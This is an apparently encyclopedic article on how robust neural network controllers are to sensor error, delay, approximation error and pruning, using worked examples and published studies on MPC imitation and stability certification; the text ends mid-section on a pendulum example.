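# Robustness of neural network controllers to perturbation

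## Neural network controllers and what robustness means for them

A neural network controller is a trained neural network that operates a machine or industrial process, which control engineers call the plant. It takes in measurements, such as a robot's joint angles or a reactor's temperature, and sends commands to motors, valves or control surfaces, often many times a second. The rule that maps measurements to commands is called the controller, or policy. A neural network is one way to represent this rule. It computes layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple nonlinear step, and training sets the weights.

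Neural network controllers often work well under the conditions they were trained in but fail when a sensor is slightly off or a motor is weaker than expected. Any departure from training conditions is called a perturbation, and conditions without one are called nominal. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, defines robustness as the ability to cope with variation or uncertainty in the environment, and notes that designers pursue it with respect to specific uncertainties. A claim that a controller is robust is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the perturbation and its size.

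The state of a plant is the set of numbers that, together with later actions and outside forces, determines what it does next. For a cart on a track, these are position and speed. A measurement is the sensors' reading of the state, usually noisy and often incomplete. The controller turns the measurement into an action, the action changes the state, and the new state changes the next measurement, so plant and controller form a closed loop. According to FBSwiki's summary chapter *Introduction*, feedback keeps a plant on course even when its parameters change by correcting the gap between actual and desired values, but it also carries sensor noise into the plant's motion and can make the system unstable if used badly.

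### Two routes to a trained controller

One way to train a neural network controller is to have it imitate a controller that already works. This expert may be a human operator or model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly solves an optimization over a short future horizon and applies the first action. The operator is expensive and the optimization may be too slow for a fast machine, whereas a network computes its action almost at once. Engineers therefore record many pairs of states and expert actions and train a network to reproduce the action from the state, a method called behavior cloning. Training reduces the average gap between the network's action and the expert's on the recorded states, but it does not measure what happens after a slightly wrong action has changed the plant's state.

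Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The network acts, a reward function scores each step, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the return, which is the total reward in one episode. This takes a great many trials. Trials on real hardware are costly, as *Robust Reinforcement Learning* explains, so most training happens in a simulator. The simulator rarely captures all the physics, and performance tends to drop when the controller moves to the real machine.

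Either route can produce a brittle controller. The main causes of brittleness are approximation error, poor fit in some regions of the state space, imitation errors that grow over time, overfitting to the simulator, and training that stops at a local optimum.

### A loop small enough to work out by hand

Take a plant whose state is a single number x, its distance from a target at zero:

x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t)

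Here u(t) is the action at step t. With no action, x grows by 10 percent a step, much as a broomstick balanced on a palm tips faster the further it leans. With the controller u = −0.6x, the system becomes x(t+1) = 0.5x(t), so if x starts at 8, it goes to 4, 2, 1 and so on. A neural network with two hidden units can compute this controller exactly. One unit outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise, the other outputs −x when x is negative and zero otherwise, and the last layer adds the two with weights −0.6 and +0.6.

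**Stability.** A loop is stable if a small push causes only a small deviation, and asymptotically stable if the deviation also shrinks to zero. In this example, each step multiplies the state by a fixed factor, so deviations shrink to zero whenever that factor is between −1 and 1.

**Gain margin.** Suppose something multiplies the control action by k. A weak motor makes k less than one, and a miscalibrated amplifier may make it greater than one. The factor becomes 1.1 − 0.6k, which lies between −1 and 1 for any k from about 0.17 to 3.5. Below that range, the action is too weak to stop the deviation from growing. If k is too large, each correction overshoots the target by more than the deviation it was correcting.

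**Delay margin.** If the controller uses a measurement one step old, the loop is x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) − 0.6x(t−1). Solutions that are multiplied by z at each step satisfy z² − 1.1z + 0.6 = 0. Both roots are complex with size 0.77, so the state oscillates and settles. A delay of two steps gives z³ − 1.1z² + 0.6 = 0, whose largest roots have size 1.004. The state then oscillates with a period of about eleven steps, and the oscillations grow by 0.4 percent per step. They take about 165 steps to double, so a short test could easily miss the fault.

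Engineers often find the same limit by analyzing the loop's frequency response. The lecture notes *stability margins* define phase margin as the lag a loop can take on before it reaches the boundary of stability, measured at the frequency where a signal keeps its original size after one trip around the loop. In the example, that frequency is one cycle per eleven steps and the phase margin is about 64 degrees. Each step of delay adds about 33 degrees of lag, so the delay margin is 1.97 steps and a two-step delay is slightly too long.

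The **Lipschitz constant** of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. For u = −0.6x it is 0.6, so a sensor error of 0.1 changes the action by at most 0.06. A small constant limits the harm that a bad measurement can do through any one action, but it does not make a loop stable. A controller that always outputs zero has a Lipschitz constant of zero, and x grows without bound under it. The controller u = +0.6x has the same constant as the working controller u = −0.6x but makes x grow by 70 percent a step, because the constant does not depend on whether the action opposes the deviation or adds to it.

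Lipschitz constants also affect how large a network should be. According to *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026), a deeper or wider network may model the plant's dynamics better, but it can also have larger Lipschitz constants, which reduce how much unmodeled behavior the closed loop can tolerate. The paper leaves open how steep this trade-off is.

*Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) introduces **Lyapunov functions** with a damped pendulum. The pendulum's motion has no simple formula, but friction drains its energy, so it must come to rest. A Lyapunov function generalizes energy. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls as the loop runs. For the example loop, V = x² works, since V(t+1) = 0.25V(t). With the gain multiplied by k, V changes by the factor (1.1 − 0.6k)² at each step, so it still falls if k varies unpredictably between, say,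 0.2 and 3.4. With delay, the loop's state also includes a remembered measurement, and x² can rise for a step even though the loop is stable (a start at 1 with an old reading of 0 leads to 1.1). A valid Lyapunov function for the delayed loop has to include both x and the remembered measurement.

**Region of attraction.** The loop as written settles from any starting state, but real motors have limits. If u cannot go beyond 1 in either direction, a plant at x = 10 moves to 11 − 1 = 10 and stays there, and a plant that starts further out keeps moving away. The region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the loop settles, is therefore everything strictly between −10 and 10. With a motor limit of 0.8, it shrinks to between −8 and 8. Tedrake gives a similar example in continuous time, dx/dt = −x + αx³. With α = 1, the region extends to 1 on either side of zero. If α is known only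 to lie between 0.75 and 1.5, the region that can be guaranteed extends to about 0.82.

### Kinds of perturbation

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with more than sixty simulated tasks, sorts perturbations by where they enter the loop: in the controller's observations, in the action sent to the plant, or in the plant and its surroundings. It also distinguishes random noise from errors that an adversary chooses for the damage they do, and changes in the robot's body from changes in its environment. A finer list is more useful for engineering, and the small loop gives a figure for every item on it.

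| Perturbation | Change to the example | What the loop does |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | x(0) lies far from the target | Settles from any start; from within ±10 if the action cannot exceed 1 |
| Sensor error | The sensor reads x + e, with e constant | Settles at −1.2e instead of zero |
| Outside force | A constant d adds to every step | Settles at 2d |
| Weak actuator | The plant receives only a fraction η of the action | Settles if η is above about 0.17 |
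| Delay | The action depends on an old measurement | Settles with one step of delay; swings grow slowly with two |
| Wrong plant parameter | The 1.1 is really some other number a | Settles if a lies between −0.4 and 1.6 |
| Changed network weights | The −0.6 becomes −w | Settles if w lies between 0.1 and 2.1 |

Published models of real plants take much the same form. *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025), a paper on recovery from faults, multiplies each actuator's command by an unknown factor between 0 and 1, where 1 means a healthy actuator, and adds a bounded disturbance. Weights change when engineers round them to fit a small chip or when the hardware is imprecise. *Efficient and robust control with spikes that constrain free energy* (2026) tested a controller made of spiking neurons, units that communicate in brief pulses. It kept working when the experimenters varied its connection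 weights by up to 10 percent and raised its internal delays from one millisecond to five. Robots that steer by camera can face sensor perturbations even when the camera works properly. *RoboPRO* (2026) cites studies in which new lighting, a different background texture or a moved camera greatly reduced the success of learned policies.

Ordinary random noise can degrade a neural network controller's performance. Gu and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to control HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the measured state or the action. Performance fell quickly as the noise grew, and it fell most when the noise appeared only after training. On another simulated robot, sensor errors that a language model had chosen to be harmful reduced performance more than random errors within the same range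 of sizes. A figure for how much noise a controller tolerates therefore means little unless it specifies whether the noise is random or worst-case.

### Why robustness belongs to the loop

The robustness of the controller u = −0.6x depends on the plant it controls. If the plant's growth factor is 0.9 instead of 1.1, the plant settles by itself, so the loop stays stable even with a dead motor, and a two-step delay no longer destabilizes it. If the factor is 1.7, the state grows by 10 percent a step even without a perturbation. The weights and the Lipschitz constant are the same in all three loops, so inspecting the network alone cannot distinguish them.

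The effect of damaging the network also depends on the plant. If the network loses the hidden unit that handles negative values of x, the plant with factor 1.1 still settles from any positive start, but from a negative start it receives no correction and diverges. With factor 0.9, the damaged network still works well. *Episodically adapted network-based controllers* (2025) reports a similar experiment that disabled some of the units in a trained network. The network was much more robust to this damage when it drove a point mass to a target than when it stabilized a pendulum. One would expect this if the plant matters, since a missing correction does less harm to a point mass than to a pendulum that is about to fall.

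The other reason is that a controller's errors can carry over into later steps. An image classifier that receives a perturbed picture gives one wrong label, and the next picture is unaffected. *ARB4WM* (2026) points out that perturbing a controller can alter the action, the states that follow and the return for the whole episode. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes adversarial perturbations as compounding along the trajectory. Whether an error grows or fades depends on the loop. In the running example, a single reading that is off by 0.1 displaces the state by 0.06, then 0.03, then 0.015. On the plant with factor 1.7, the same displacement would keep growing. A lasting sensor error is worse than a single one even in the running example. The controller multiplies the error by 0.6, but once the loop has settled, the state is off by 1.2 times the error.

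### Optimal controllers without guaranteed margins

None of this is unique to neural networks. In the 1960s and 1970s the most admired method of controller design was linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. It assumes a linear plant with random disturbances and noisy sensors, and finds the controller with the lowest expected cost, where cost is a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared actions. In the resulting controller, a Kalman filter estimates the state from the noisy measurements using a model of the plant, and a linear-quadratic (LQ) regulator multiplies that estimate by fixed gains.

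By 1975 the method was in difficulty. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recount a classified study of an LQG controller for a Trident submarine, in which the submarine unexpectedly surfaced in simulations of moderately rough seas. A study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft was also disappointing. Results for the LQ regulator by itself were more encouraging. P. K. Wong, a student at MIT, proved in 1975 that with exact knowledge of the state, the regulator stays stable if the gain in every control channel falls by half or rises without limit. Safonov and Michael Athans soon showed that it also has a phase margin of 60 degrees. It was natural to hope that the complete LQG controller had similar margins.

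Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, ended that hope with an abstract of three words: "There are none." The proof is a counterexample, a plant with two states, one input and one output. Doyle multiplied the control action by a factor m, nominally 1, while the Kalman filter went on assuming that m was 1. Stability then requires

1 + (1 − m)df > 0, with d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q)

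where σ is the strength of the random disturbance and q the weight on deviations in the cost. So m must stay below 1 + 1/(df). With σ and q both equal to 1, a gain about 6 percent too high makes the loop unstable. With both at 10,000, an excess of a hundredth of a percent does it. Since a designer may choose q and σ as large as he likes, the margin can be as small as anyone cares to make it, and yet every one of these controllers is optimal for its nominal plant. Designers of the time often adjusted these very settings in the belief that they were improving the loop's sensitivity.

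The same applies to trained networks. Optimality under a nominal model does not guarantee any robustness margin around that model, whether the optimum comes from solving equations or from gradient descent. A designer who wants a margin has to make it an explicit design requirement.

Robust control grew out of making the error in the plant model an explicit part of the design problem. In 1981 George Zames introduced H-infinity methods, which limit the largest factor by which a closed loop can amplify the energy of any disturbance. In the running example, suppose the plant's growth factor of 1.1 is wrong by an unknown amount δ. The loop becomes x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + δx(t), so the model error acts like an outside force of size δx(t). Without this term, the loop amplifies a force by a factor of at most two. If δ is between −0.5 and 0.5, the force fed back around the loop is therefore smaller than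 the original force, and the small-gain theorem guarantees stability. This guarantee covers growth factors between 0.6 and 1.6. The true range for a constant factor is −0.4 to 1.6, so the guarantee is exact at the top and pessimistic at the bottom, but it also covers a δ that changes from step to step.

In 1982, Doyle introduced the structured singular value, a measure for plants with several separate uncertain quantities. In *Robust and optimal control*, Doyle (1996) judged that the distinction between the two fields had effectively disappeared, since the later H-infinity solutions are based on much the same equations as LQG. He also called the notion of guaranteed margins "a bit silly" and said that even the LQ guarantees had no practical value.

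Robust control instead gives a worst-case guarantee for a stated set of perturbations. Tedrake's chapter on robust control, in the same course notes, gives the example of a drone that will not crash as long as gusts stay below 35 miles an hour. This guarantee requires no statistics about the wind, but a controller designed for the worst gust may be cautious and fly less well on an ordinary day. Most of the classical theory also assumes that both the plant and the controller are linear, which a neural network is not. The underlying ideas still apply. For instance, *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) gives conditions under which a neural controller and a neural Lyapunov function together prove stability despite bounded errors in the data.

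## How approximation error upsets the closed loop

Suppose the expert would choose the action κ(x) in state x, and the network trained to copy it chooses κ(x) + e(x). The plant then moves exactly as it would if the expert were in control and a disturbance added e(x) to its commands. Robust control can therefore treat approximation error as it treats outside disturbances. Unlike random noise, though, the error is the same each time the loop returns to the same state, so it need not average out.

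### From a wrong action to a wrong state

Write the plant as x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)). Let L_u be its input Lipschitz constant, the one for changes in the action. If the network's error never exceeds ε, one step displaces the state by at most L_u ε. The next step can multiply that displacement by up to L_x, the plant's Lipschitz constant with respect to the state, and adds a new error on top. After n steps the displacement is at most

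L_u ε (1 + L_x + L_x² + … + L_xⁿ⁻¹) = L_u ε (L_xⁿ − 1)/(L_x − 1)

Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, use this sum to calculate the margin a predictive controller must leave for the errors of its network copy. One of their simulated plants is a drone that moves only vertically, with L_x = 1.05 and L_u = 0.05. They allow the network a thrust error of 3 newtons, in a range from −30 to 30, plus a very small outside disturbance. After 29 steps the displacement can reach 9.4. The drone's permitted altitudes span 60 meters and its permitted velocities span 50 meters per second. The controller must plan to stay 9.4 away from both ends of each range, so it loses about a third of each.

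The sum is pessimistic for a loop with good feedback, because it compares two runs of the plant under the same sequence of actions. In the running example, L_u is 1 and L_x is 1.1, so an error of 0.03 gives a bound of 0.48 after ten steps and 35 after fifty. But the controller u = −0.6x responds to each displacement, so the loop at most doubles a disturbance and the displacement never exceeds 0.06. Both bounds assume that the error stays within ε at every state the loop reaches, but a network's error usually grows once the state leaves the region the training data cover.

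### An accurate network with an unstable target

If the threshold of each hidden unit shifts by 0.05 in the two-unit network that computes −0.6x exactly, the network outputs zero when |x| is below 0.05 and −0.6(|x| − 0.05)sign(x) outside that dead zone. The error is 0.6|x| inside the zone and 0.03 everywhere else, so it never exceeds 0.03. At x = 10, where the correct action is −6, the error is half a percent of the action.

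Inside the dead zone the controller applies no correction, and x grows by 10 percent a step. A deviation of 0.001 takes 42 steps to leave the zone. For positive x outside the zone, the loop is x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.03, which settles at 0.06. From x = 8, the state goes to 4.03, 2.045 and 1.0525, and eventually settles at 0.06. The origin was stable under the exact controller but is now unstable, and the state settles on one side of it or the other. Since 0.06 is also the worst-case bound, no network with an error limit of 0.03 could cause a larger lasting offset in this loop.

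The controller u = −0.57x has an error of 0.03|x|, which reaches 0.3 at x = 10, ten times the error of the dead-zone network, and its average error between −10 and 10 is five times that network's. Yet it multiplies the state by 0.53 at each step and brings it to zero. Someone choosing between the two by test error would pick the dead-zone network, which cannot hold the state at its target. Near the target, stability requires the slope of the network's output to lie between −2.1 and −0.1, and the dead-zone network's slope there is zero.

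### Why universal approximation does not help

According to the universal approximation theorem, a large enough network can match any continuous function on a bounded region to within any chosen error. The theorem bounds the difference between the two functions' values but not between their slopes, so even a network that closely matches the expert may not share its stability. If the dead zone has half-width w instead of 0.05, the largest error is 0.6w and the state settles at 1.2w. Both shrink as w does, but the origin is unstable for every w above zero.

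The universal approximation theorem guarantees only that an accurate enough network exists. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, point out that the number of hidden units needed for a given accuracy is not known in advance, and that training typically finds only a local optimum. The theorem also assumes that the function being approximated is continuous, which the expert controller may not be. For example, an MPC controller steering around an obstacle may switch abruptly from passing on the left to passing on the right. A continuous network has nearly the same output on both sides of such a jump, so its error on at least one side must be about half the jump's height or more.

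Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021), in *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, compared accuracy with stability on a much larger plant. They simulated an unstable version of Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow, with 64 state variables and two control inputs. They trained networks on 8 to 128 optimal trajectories, with ten repetitions for each amount of data, and ran every controller from 100 starting states at the edge of the training region. More accurate networks were stable more often, but some very accurate ones failed, and networks with similar test error could differ in stability. In one run the state followed the optimal path closely until about time 15 and then diverged.

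Part of the explanation is that a test set can miss the worst error. The same paper proves that if the largest error anywhere in a region around the target is small enough, every trajectory that starts close to the target ends within a distance of it proportional to that error. The offset of 0.06, twice the error limit, is an example. But a test measures the error only at the points tested, and the test set had 66,060 points. Suppose the network is badly wrong only in a pocket one tenth as wide as the region in each of six dimensions. That pocket fills a millionth of the volume, and 66,060 independent random points would all miss it about 94 percent of the time. With 64 dimensions, the chance of hitting such a pocket is far smaller.

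To fix this, they build a linear-quadratic regulator into the controller. In one of their two designs, the action is the regulator's action, plus the network's output, minus the network's output at the target, with a smooth limit on the total. The two network terms cancel at the target, so the target remains an equilibrium whatever the weights are. In the 100 simulations, every controller of both designs stabilized the plant, even those with poor test accuracy. In the running example, a network part that outputs zero near the target would do no harm, because −0.6x would still be acting. The built-in regulator does not guarantee stability, since the trained part can still change the controller's slope at the target. They rely on the regulator's wide gain and phase margins, which Doyle thought had no practical use, to absorb that change.

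### Making the expert tolerate its copy

Much of the work on guarantees concerns networks that replace MPC. An MPC controller can come with proofs of stability and constraint satisfaction, but these proofs hold for the solution of its optimization problem. In their review *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control*, Gonzalez Arango, Asadi and colleagues (2023) note that the guarantees disappear when a network replaces the solver, unless the designer takes steps to preserve them.

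Hertneck and colleagues account for the approximation error before training the network. They choose an error limit η and design an MPC controller whose guarantees hold when its action is disturbed by up to η. They then train a network to copy the controller and check whether the network's error stays within η. If it does, the error is one of the disturbances that the design already covers.

MPC plans a path that obeys the constraints and ends in a terminal set, a small region around the target where a simple, known controller can take over. A slightly wrong action puts the plant off this path, and the next optimization might then have no solution. To leave room for such errors, Hertneck and colleagues make the controller plan against constraints tighter than the real ones, and tighten them more for steps further ahead. They assume that some feedback law can shrink the distance between neighboring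 trajectories by a fixed factor at each step. The total tightening then adds up like 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, and stays finite however long the plan is.

Under these conditions they prove that the optimization always has a solution, that the constraints hold, and that the state converges to a small set around the target. The state can still settle slightly off the target, as it does at 0.06. If η is small enough that this set lies inside the terminal set, switching to the terminal controller there brings the state to the target itself. In the running example, one could switch from the dead-zone network to the exact −0.6x once |x| falls below 0.1.

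Their test case is a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables, temperature and concentration. The controller sets the coolant flow to hold the reactor at an unstable operating point. They chose η = 0.0051, about a quarter of a percent of the range of coolant flow. The reactor's input Lipschitz constant is 0.0055, so an error of this size moves the state by less than 0.00003 in one step, and the permitted range is 0.4 wide. But the plan is 180 steps long, and by their formula the constraints at its end are about 27 percent tighter than the real ones.

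An older method that tightens constraints using only Lipschitz constants would have allowed an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹ on the same reactor. No trained network could meet that limit, because 64-bit arithmetic cannot distinguish numbers near 1 that differ by less than about 10⁻¹⁶. The increase from 10⁻⁴¹ to 0.0051 comes from better analysis of the expert, not from better learning.

### Checking the copy with Hoeffding's inequality

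To train the network, Hertneck and colleagues solved the MPC problem on a fine grid of states, which gave 1.6 million pairs of states and actions. The network was small, with hidden layers of 2, 50 and 50 units. They then drew random starting states and simulated the reactor under the network until it reached the terminal set. At each state, they solved the MPC problem and compared its solution with the network's action. A trajectory passed only if the difference stayed within η at every state.

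Each trajectory thus either passes or fails, and the starting states are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the sample pass rate is likely to be from the true pass rate. For p trajectories, the probability that the two rates differ by ε_h or more is at most 2 exp(−2pε_h²). Of 34,980 trajectories, 99.87 percent passed. At 99 percent confidence, ε_h is 0.0087, so the true pass rate is at least 99 percent. Since a pass implies stability and constraint satisfaction, the same lower bound applies to the probability of each.

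About 45 trajectories failed the comparison. The proof does not cover those runs, but the reactor did not necessarily become unstable in them. The uncovered starting states could all lie in one region of the state space, so the 99 percent figure would be too high for a plant that often starts there. The guarantee also applies only to the simulated reactor and makes no allowance for errors in the model. Finally, Hoeffding's inequality applies to a sample whose size is fixed beforehand, while the published algorithm enlarges the sample until the test passes or the sample reaches a maximum size. Unless corrected for, this repeated testing makes the true confidence somewhat lower than stated.

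The procedure took roughly 500 hours on a four-core PC, though the sampling and validation could run in parallel. The network computes an action in 3 milliseconds, compared with 0.71 seconds for the optimization. Engineers still use this method. In *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) fix the allowable error in advance, tighten the constraints to match, and alternate between training and checking until the network meets the limit in a probabilistic sense.

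This approach is harder to apply to a plant with more variables. Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2020) used it on a real robot arm in *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*. They improved the test by measuring how far the network's error moves the next state, rather than how large the error is, and by reserving part of the allowance for errors in the plant model. The controller had 11 inputs, eight for the arm's state and three for its target position. Even with about 50 million training examples and 5 million weights, the network met the criterion at only about 90 percent of sampled points. Because one bad point fails a whole trajectory, they could not give a high-probability guarantee. They saw no failures in the reported experiments, although the network controller sometimes exceeded the acceleration limits, which they attributed mainly to sensor noise and a high feedback gain.

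The statistical check can also be run without the design that makes its result meaningful. The impact wrench in *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (Benazet, Ricca and colleagues, 2025) needed a new torque command every millisecond, but MPC took 116 milliseconds on average even on a desktop processor. Their neural network took 0.24 milliseconds. They trained it on 1.5 million examples and ran the Hoeffding test on 35,000 simulated trajectories. The error stayed below 2 percent of the output range in 97.99 percent of the trajectories, so with 99 percent confidence the true rate is at least 97.1 percent.

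But their MPC formulation has no margin for a 2 percent error, and its state constraints are soft, so the controller may violate them for a penalty. The result shows that the network copies the MPC faithfully in simulation. It does not give the network a proof of stability, because the MPC was not designed to be robust.

On the real wrench, the network regulated the spring angle at impact much better than the speed controller it replaced. But the angle settled at about 0.16 radians instead of 0.2, which the authors attribute to a difference between the model and the tool. The hardware run was too gentle to test the main safety limit, since the old controller did not violate it either.

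### Calculating the error between data points

Alsmeier and colleagues replace the statistical test with a calculation. Suppose the state x lies within a distance r of a training state x*. Between the two, the expert's action changes by at most L_MPC r and the network's by at most L_NN r, where L_MPC and L_NN are their Lipschitz constants. At x* itself the two actions differ by at most the training error, ε_D. Adding these up, the error at x is at most (L_MPC + L_NN)r + ε_D. To keep it below a limit ε, every state therefore needs a training point within the coverage radius

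δ = (ε − ε_D)/(L_MPC + L_NN)

In the running example, both constants are 0.6. With an error limit of 0.03 and a training error of 0.01, the radius is 0.017, and 600 evenly spaced points are enough to cover the interval from −10 to 10. The number of points grows as (R/δ)ⁿ, where R is the width of the region, δ is the radius and n is the number of state variables. Halving the radius therefore doubles the data needed for one variable and multiplies it by 256 for eight.

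The main example in Alsmeier and colleagues is a simulated reactor with four state variables. They allowed an error of 0.05, a tenth of the input range, and obtained a radius of 0.0060. Covering the region required solving the MPC problem 6,417,883 times. By their scaling rule, a fifth state variable with the same range would raise that number about 67-fold, to more than 400 million. The resulting network runs 35 times as fast as the MPC controller, and its speed does not depend on the amount of training data.

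Two of the certificate's ingredients are solid. Rescaling the weights during training keeps L_NN below 3.5, using a bound that holds for all inputs, and the training error was checked at every data point. The value of L_MPC is weaker. It was estimated at 3.15 from finite differences at 10,000 points, but the steepest slope in a sample gives only a lower bound on the steepest slope overall, and the theorem needs an upper bound. The network fitted its data better than planned, with a largest error of 0.0014 instead of 0.01, which leaves some slack. With that error in the formula, the limit of 0.05 still holds if the true L_MPC is no more than about 4.6. If it is higher somewhere, the certificate fails there. The plant's Lipschitz constants were also estimated numerically, and the region of valid starting states was estimated from a grid.

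An MPC law is smooth only within regions where the same constraints are active and the optimum is well defined, and it may jump between regions. The theorem therefore also requires the training point near x to lie in the same region as x. The authors acknowledge that dense coverage does not ensure this, because the regions can have any shape. If data points lie on both sides of a large jump, the problem shows up in training, since no network with the prescribed Lipschitz constant can fit the data on both sides. A region too thin to contain a data point would go unnoticed. The proof handles the boundaries themselves by relying on random noise in the plant, which makes the probability of landing exactly on one zero.

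The guarantee is deterministic in form, but it depends on estimated quantities and an assumed geometric property, so it may prove less than its wording suggests. The controller itself may well be fine. In 100 simulated runs, its error never exceeded 0.00086, nearly 60 times smaller than the limit, and it broke no constraints.

### Measuring the extra cost instead

Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026), in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, start from the observation that a small approximation error does not in general guarantee either stability or constraint satisfaction. They measure how much worse the network's plan is than the best plan. Let V(x) be the cost of the best plan from state x. Under exact MPC, V falls at each step. If the network's plan obeys all the constraints and costs only slightly more than V(x), then V still obeys

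V(x(t+1)) ≤ ρV(x(t)) + β

with ρ below 1. Here β is the part of the extra cost that does not shrink as the state nears the target. The state converges to a neighborhood of the target whose size depends on β, and to the target itself only if β is zero.

The dead-zone network follows the same pattern. With V = x², it satisfies V(t+1) ≤ 0.5V(t) + 0.0018 at every state. In the long run V cannot stay above 0.0018/0.5 = 0.0036, so x ends up within 0.06 of zero. This bound matches the offset found earlier by following the loop step by step.

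The condition that the plan must obey the constraints is hard to meet. Wang and colleagues trained a network to control the water levels in two connected tanks by planning ten pump commands at a time. Only 38.56 percent of its plans met all the constraints, even on the 6,372 starting states in its training set. They then repaired each plan by repeatedly solving a simpler, convex problem to find a nearby plan that met the constraints. After at most ten rounds, 99.92 percent of the plans were valid. The repaired controller took 1.3 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.04 for the network alone and 140 for the full optimization.

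To bound β, Wang and colleagues split the region of starting states into smaller and smaller pieces. The bound fell to zero over much of the region but stayed positive near the target, where the dead-zone network also goes wrong. For each piece, the upper limit on the network's cost comes from 165 random samples, enough for 99 percent confidence that the limit holds for 95 percent of the states in the piece. The stability theorem requires it to hold for all of them, and Wang and colleagues state that the probabilistic version does not by itself establish stability.

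### Errors added after training

A network may also change after training, because engineers often prune it to fit a small processor, setting its least important weights to zero. Shamrai (2025), in *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies*, shows that if pruning changes one layer's weight matrix by δW, the action changes by at most C‖δW‖, where ‖δW‖ is the largest factor by which δW can lengthen a vector. The constant C is the size of the state multiplied by the norms of all the other layers, plus terms for the biases of earlier layers. If pruning affects several layers, their bounds add up.

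In the two-unit network for −0.6x, deleting the output weight of the unit that handles negative x changes the action by 0.6|x| when x is negative and not at all when x is positive. The bound on this change is 0.85|x|. For negative x, that is a modest overestimate of about 40 percent, but every further layer contributes its own factor, so the bound tends to loosen with depth.

The proof for several layers has a gap because it prunes the layers one at a time but keeps using the norms of the original matrices, and deleting a weight can raise a norm. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has norm 1.41, and replacing the −1 with zero raises the norm to 1.62. Using the new norms for layers already pruned would close the gap.

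Shamrai reports no experiments and acknowledges that the bound covers a single action, not the trajectory that follows. In the running example, if the error is at most c|x|, each step multiplies the size of the state by at most 0.5 + c, so the loop is stable for any c below 0.5. Such an error vanishes at the target and leaves no offset. For the deleted weight, the bound gives c = 0.85 and the actual value is 0.6. Both exceed 0.5, which is consistent with the divergence already seen when this network loses that unit. In a network with biases, the bound no longer vanishes at the target, and a lasting offset becomes possible again.

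When a network copies a robust MPC controller, the training error and the pruning error both count against the same allowance η. On the reactor of Hertneck and colleagues, the two errors together would have to stay below 0.0051. An engineer who prunes a network after validating it therefore has to validate it again, or show that the bound on the pruning error fits within the part of η that the training error doesn't use.

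## Poor fit and the failures a good average hides

A network's error may be large because it underfits, meaning it never learned the control law well, even on its training data. The network may have too few parameters or too little training, or the control law may have jumps that a continuous network can only approximate.

*Fast Adaptive Neural Control of Resonant Extraction at Fermilab* (2025) varied both network size and the amount of training data. Its networks even out the beam that leaves a particle accelerator, and a perfectly even beam scores 1. After training on 1,000 extractions, the average score was 0.869 for a network with 2,450 parameters and 0.931 for one with 148,610. After training on only 10, the smallest and the largest networks both scored about 0.81 and the two sizes in between did worse, so extra parameters didn't help with that little data.

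Extra size also stops helping at some point. On the robot arm in *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two hidden layers were too few, three layers of 256 units were enough, and larger networks mostly did no better. A small network can also perform poorly because of the training algorithm. In *Reliable Policy Iteration* (2025), a network with eight neurons per layer learned its task with deep Q-learning, a standard algorithm, but then lost more than half of its peak return. The paper's own algorithm solved the task with networks just as small.

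### Control laws that jump

de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022), in *Hysteresis-Based RL*, consider a point that can move around a circle in either direction at a speed of up to 1 and has to reach a target. The best law is to go the shorter way round at full speed. Directly opposite the target both ways are equally long, and the law jumps from full speed in one direction to full speed in the other.

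If a continuous network's output is positive on one side of the opposite point and negative on the other, it must be zero somewhere in between, and a point that starts there stays there. Suppose the output is K times the angle from the opposite point, up to the limit of 1. A point that starts 0.001 radians away takes 6.9 seconds to reach full speed if K is 1, and 0.46 seconds if K is 10.

A network whose output changes steeply where it must choose a direction moves away from that point faster, but it is more sensitive to noise. De Priester and colleagues trained a controller to move a point around a circle to a target, then added measurement noise of magnitude 0.1. When the point started opposite the target, the readings placed it sometimes on one side and sometimes on the other, so the controller's actions canceled and the point got stuck. A simulated vehicle that had to pass an obstacle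 on the left or the right failed in the same way. It cleared the obstacle when it started 0.15 to either side of the center line but crashed when it started on the line. They prevent this with hysteresis. They train one controller for each direction, give the two controllers overlapping regions, and switch only when the state leaves the current controller's region, so noise smaller than the overlap cannot reverse the decision.

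A jump in the control law does little harm if the closed-loop system rarely goes near it. *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization* (2026) allows the optimal law to jump, provided that the state under optimal control lands on a jump with probability zero. *From open-loop representations to closed-loop feedback implementations in differential games* (2026) fitted a network to a pursuit game whose optimal law has jumps, and the network performed almost identically to the exact solution. Swinging up a pendulum is a harder case, because the controller must select a direction exactly where the pendulum hangs at rest.

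### Changing the integrator

Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, used this pendulum to compare large and small controllers. With θ the angle from upright, ω its rate of change and a the motor torque, limited to between −2 and 2, the plant is

θ″ = 15 sin θ + 3a

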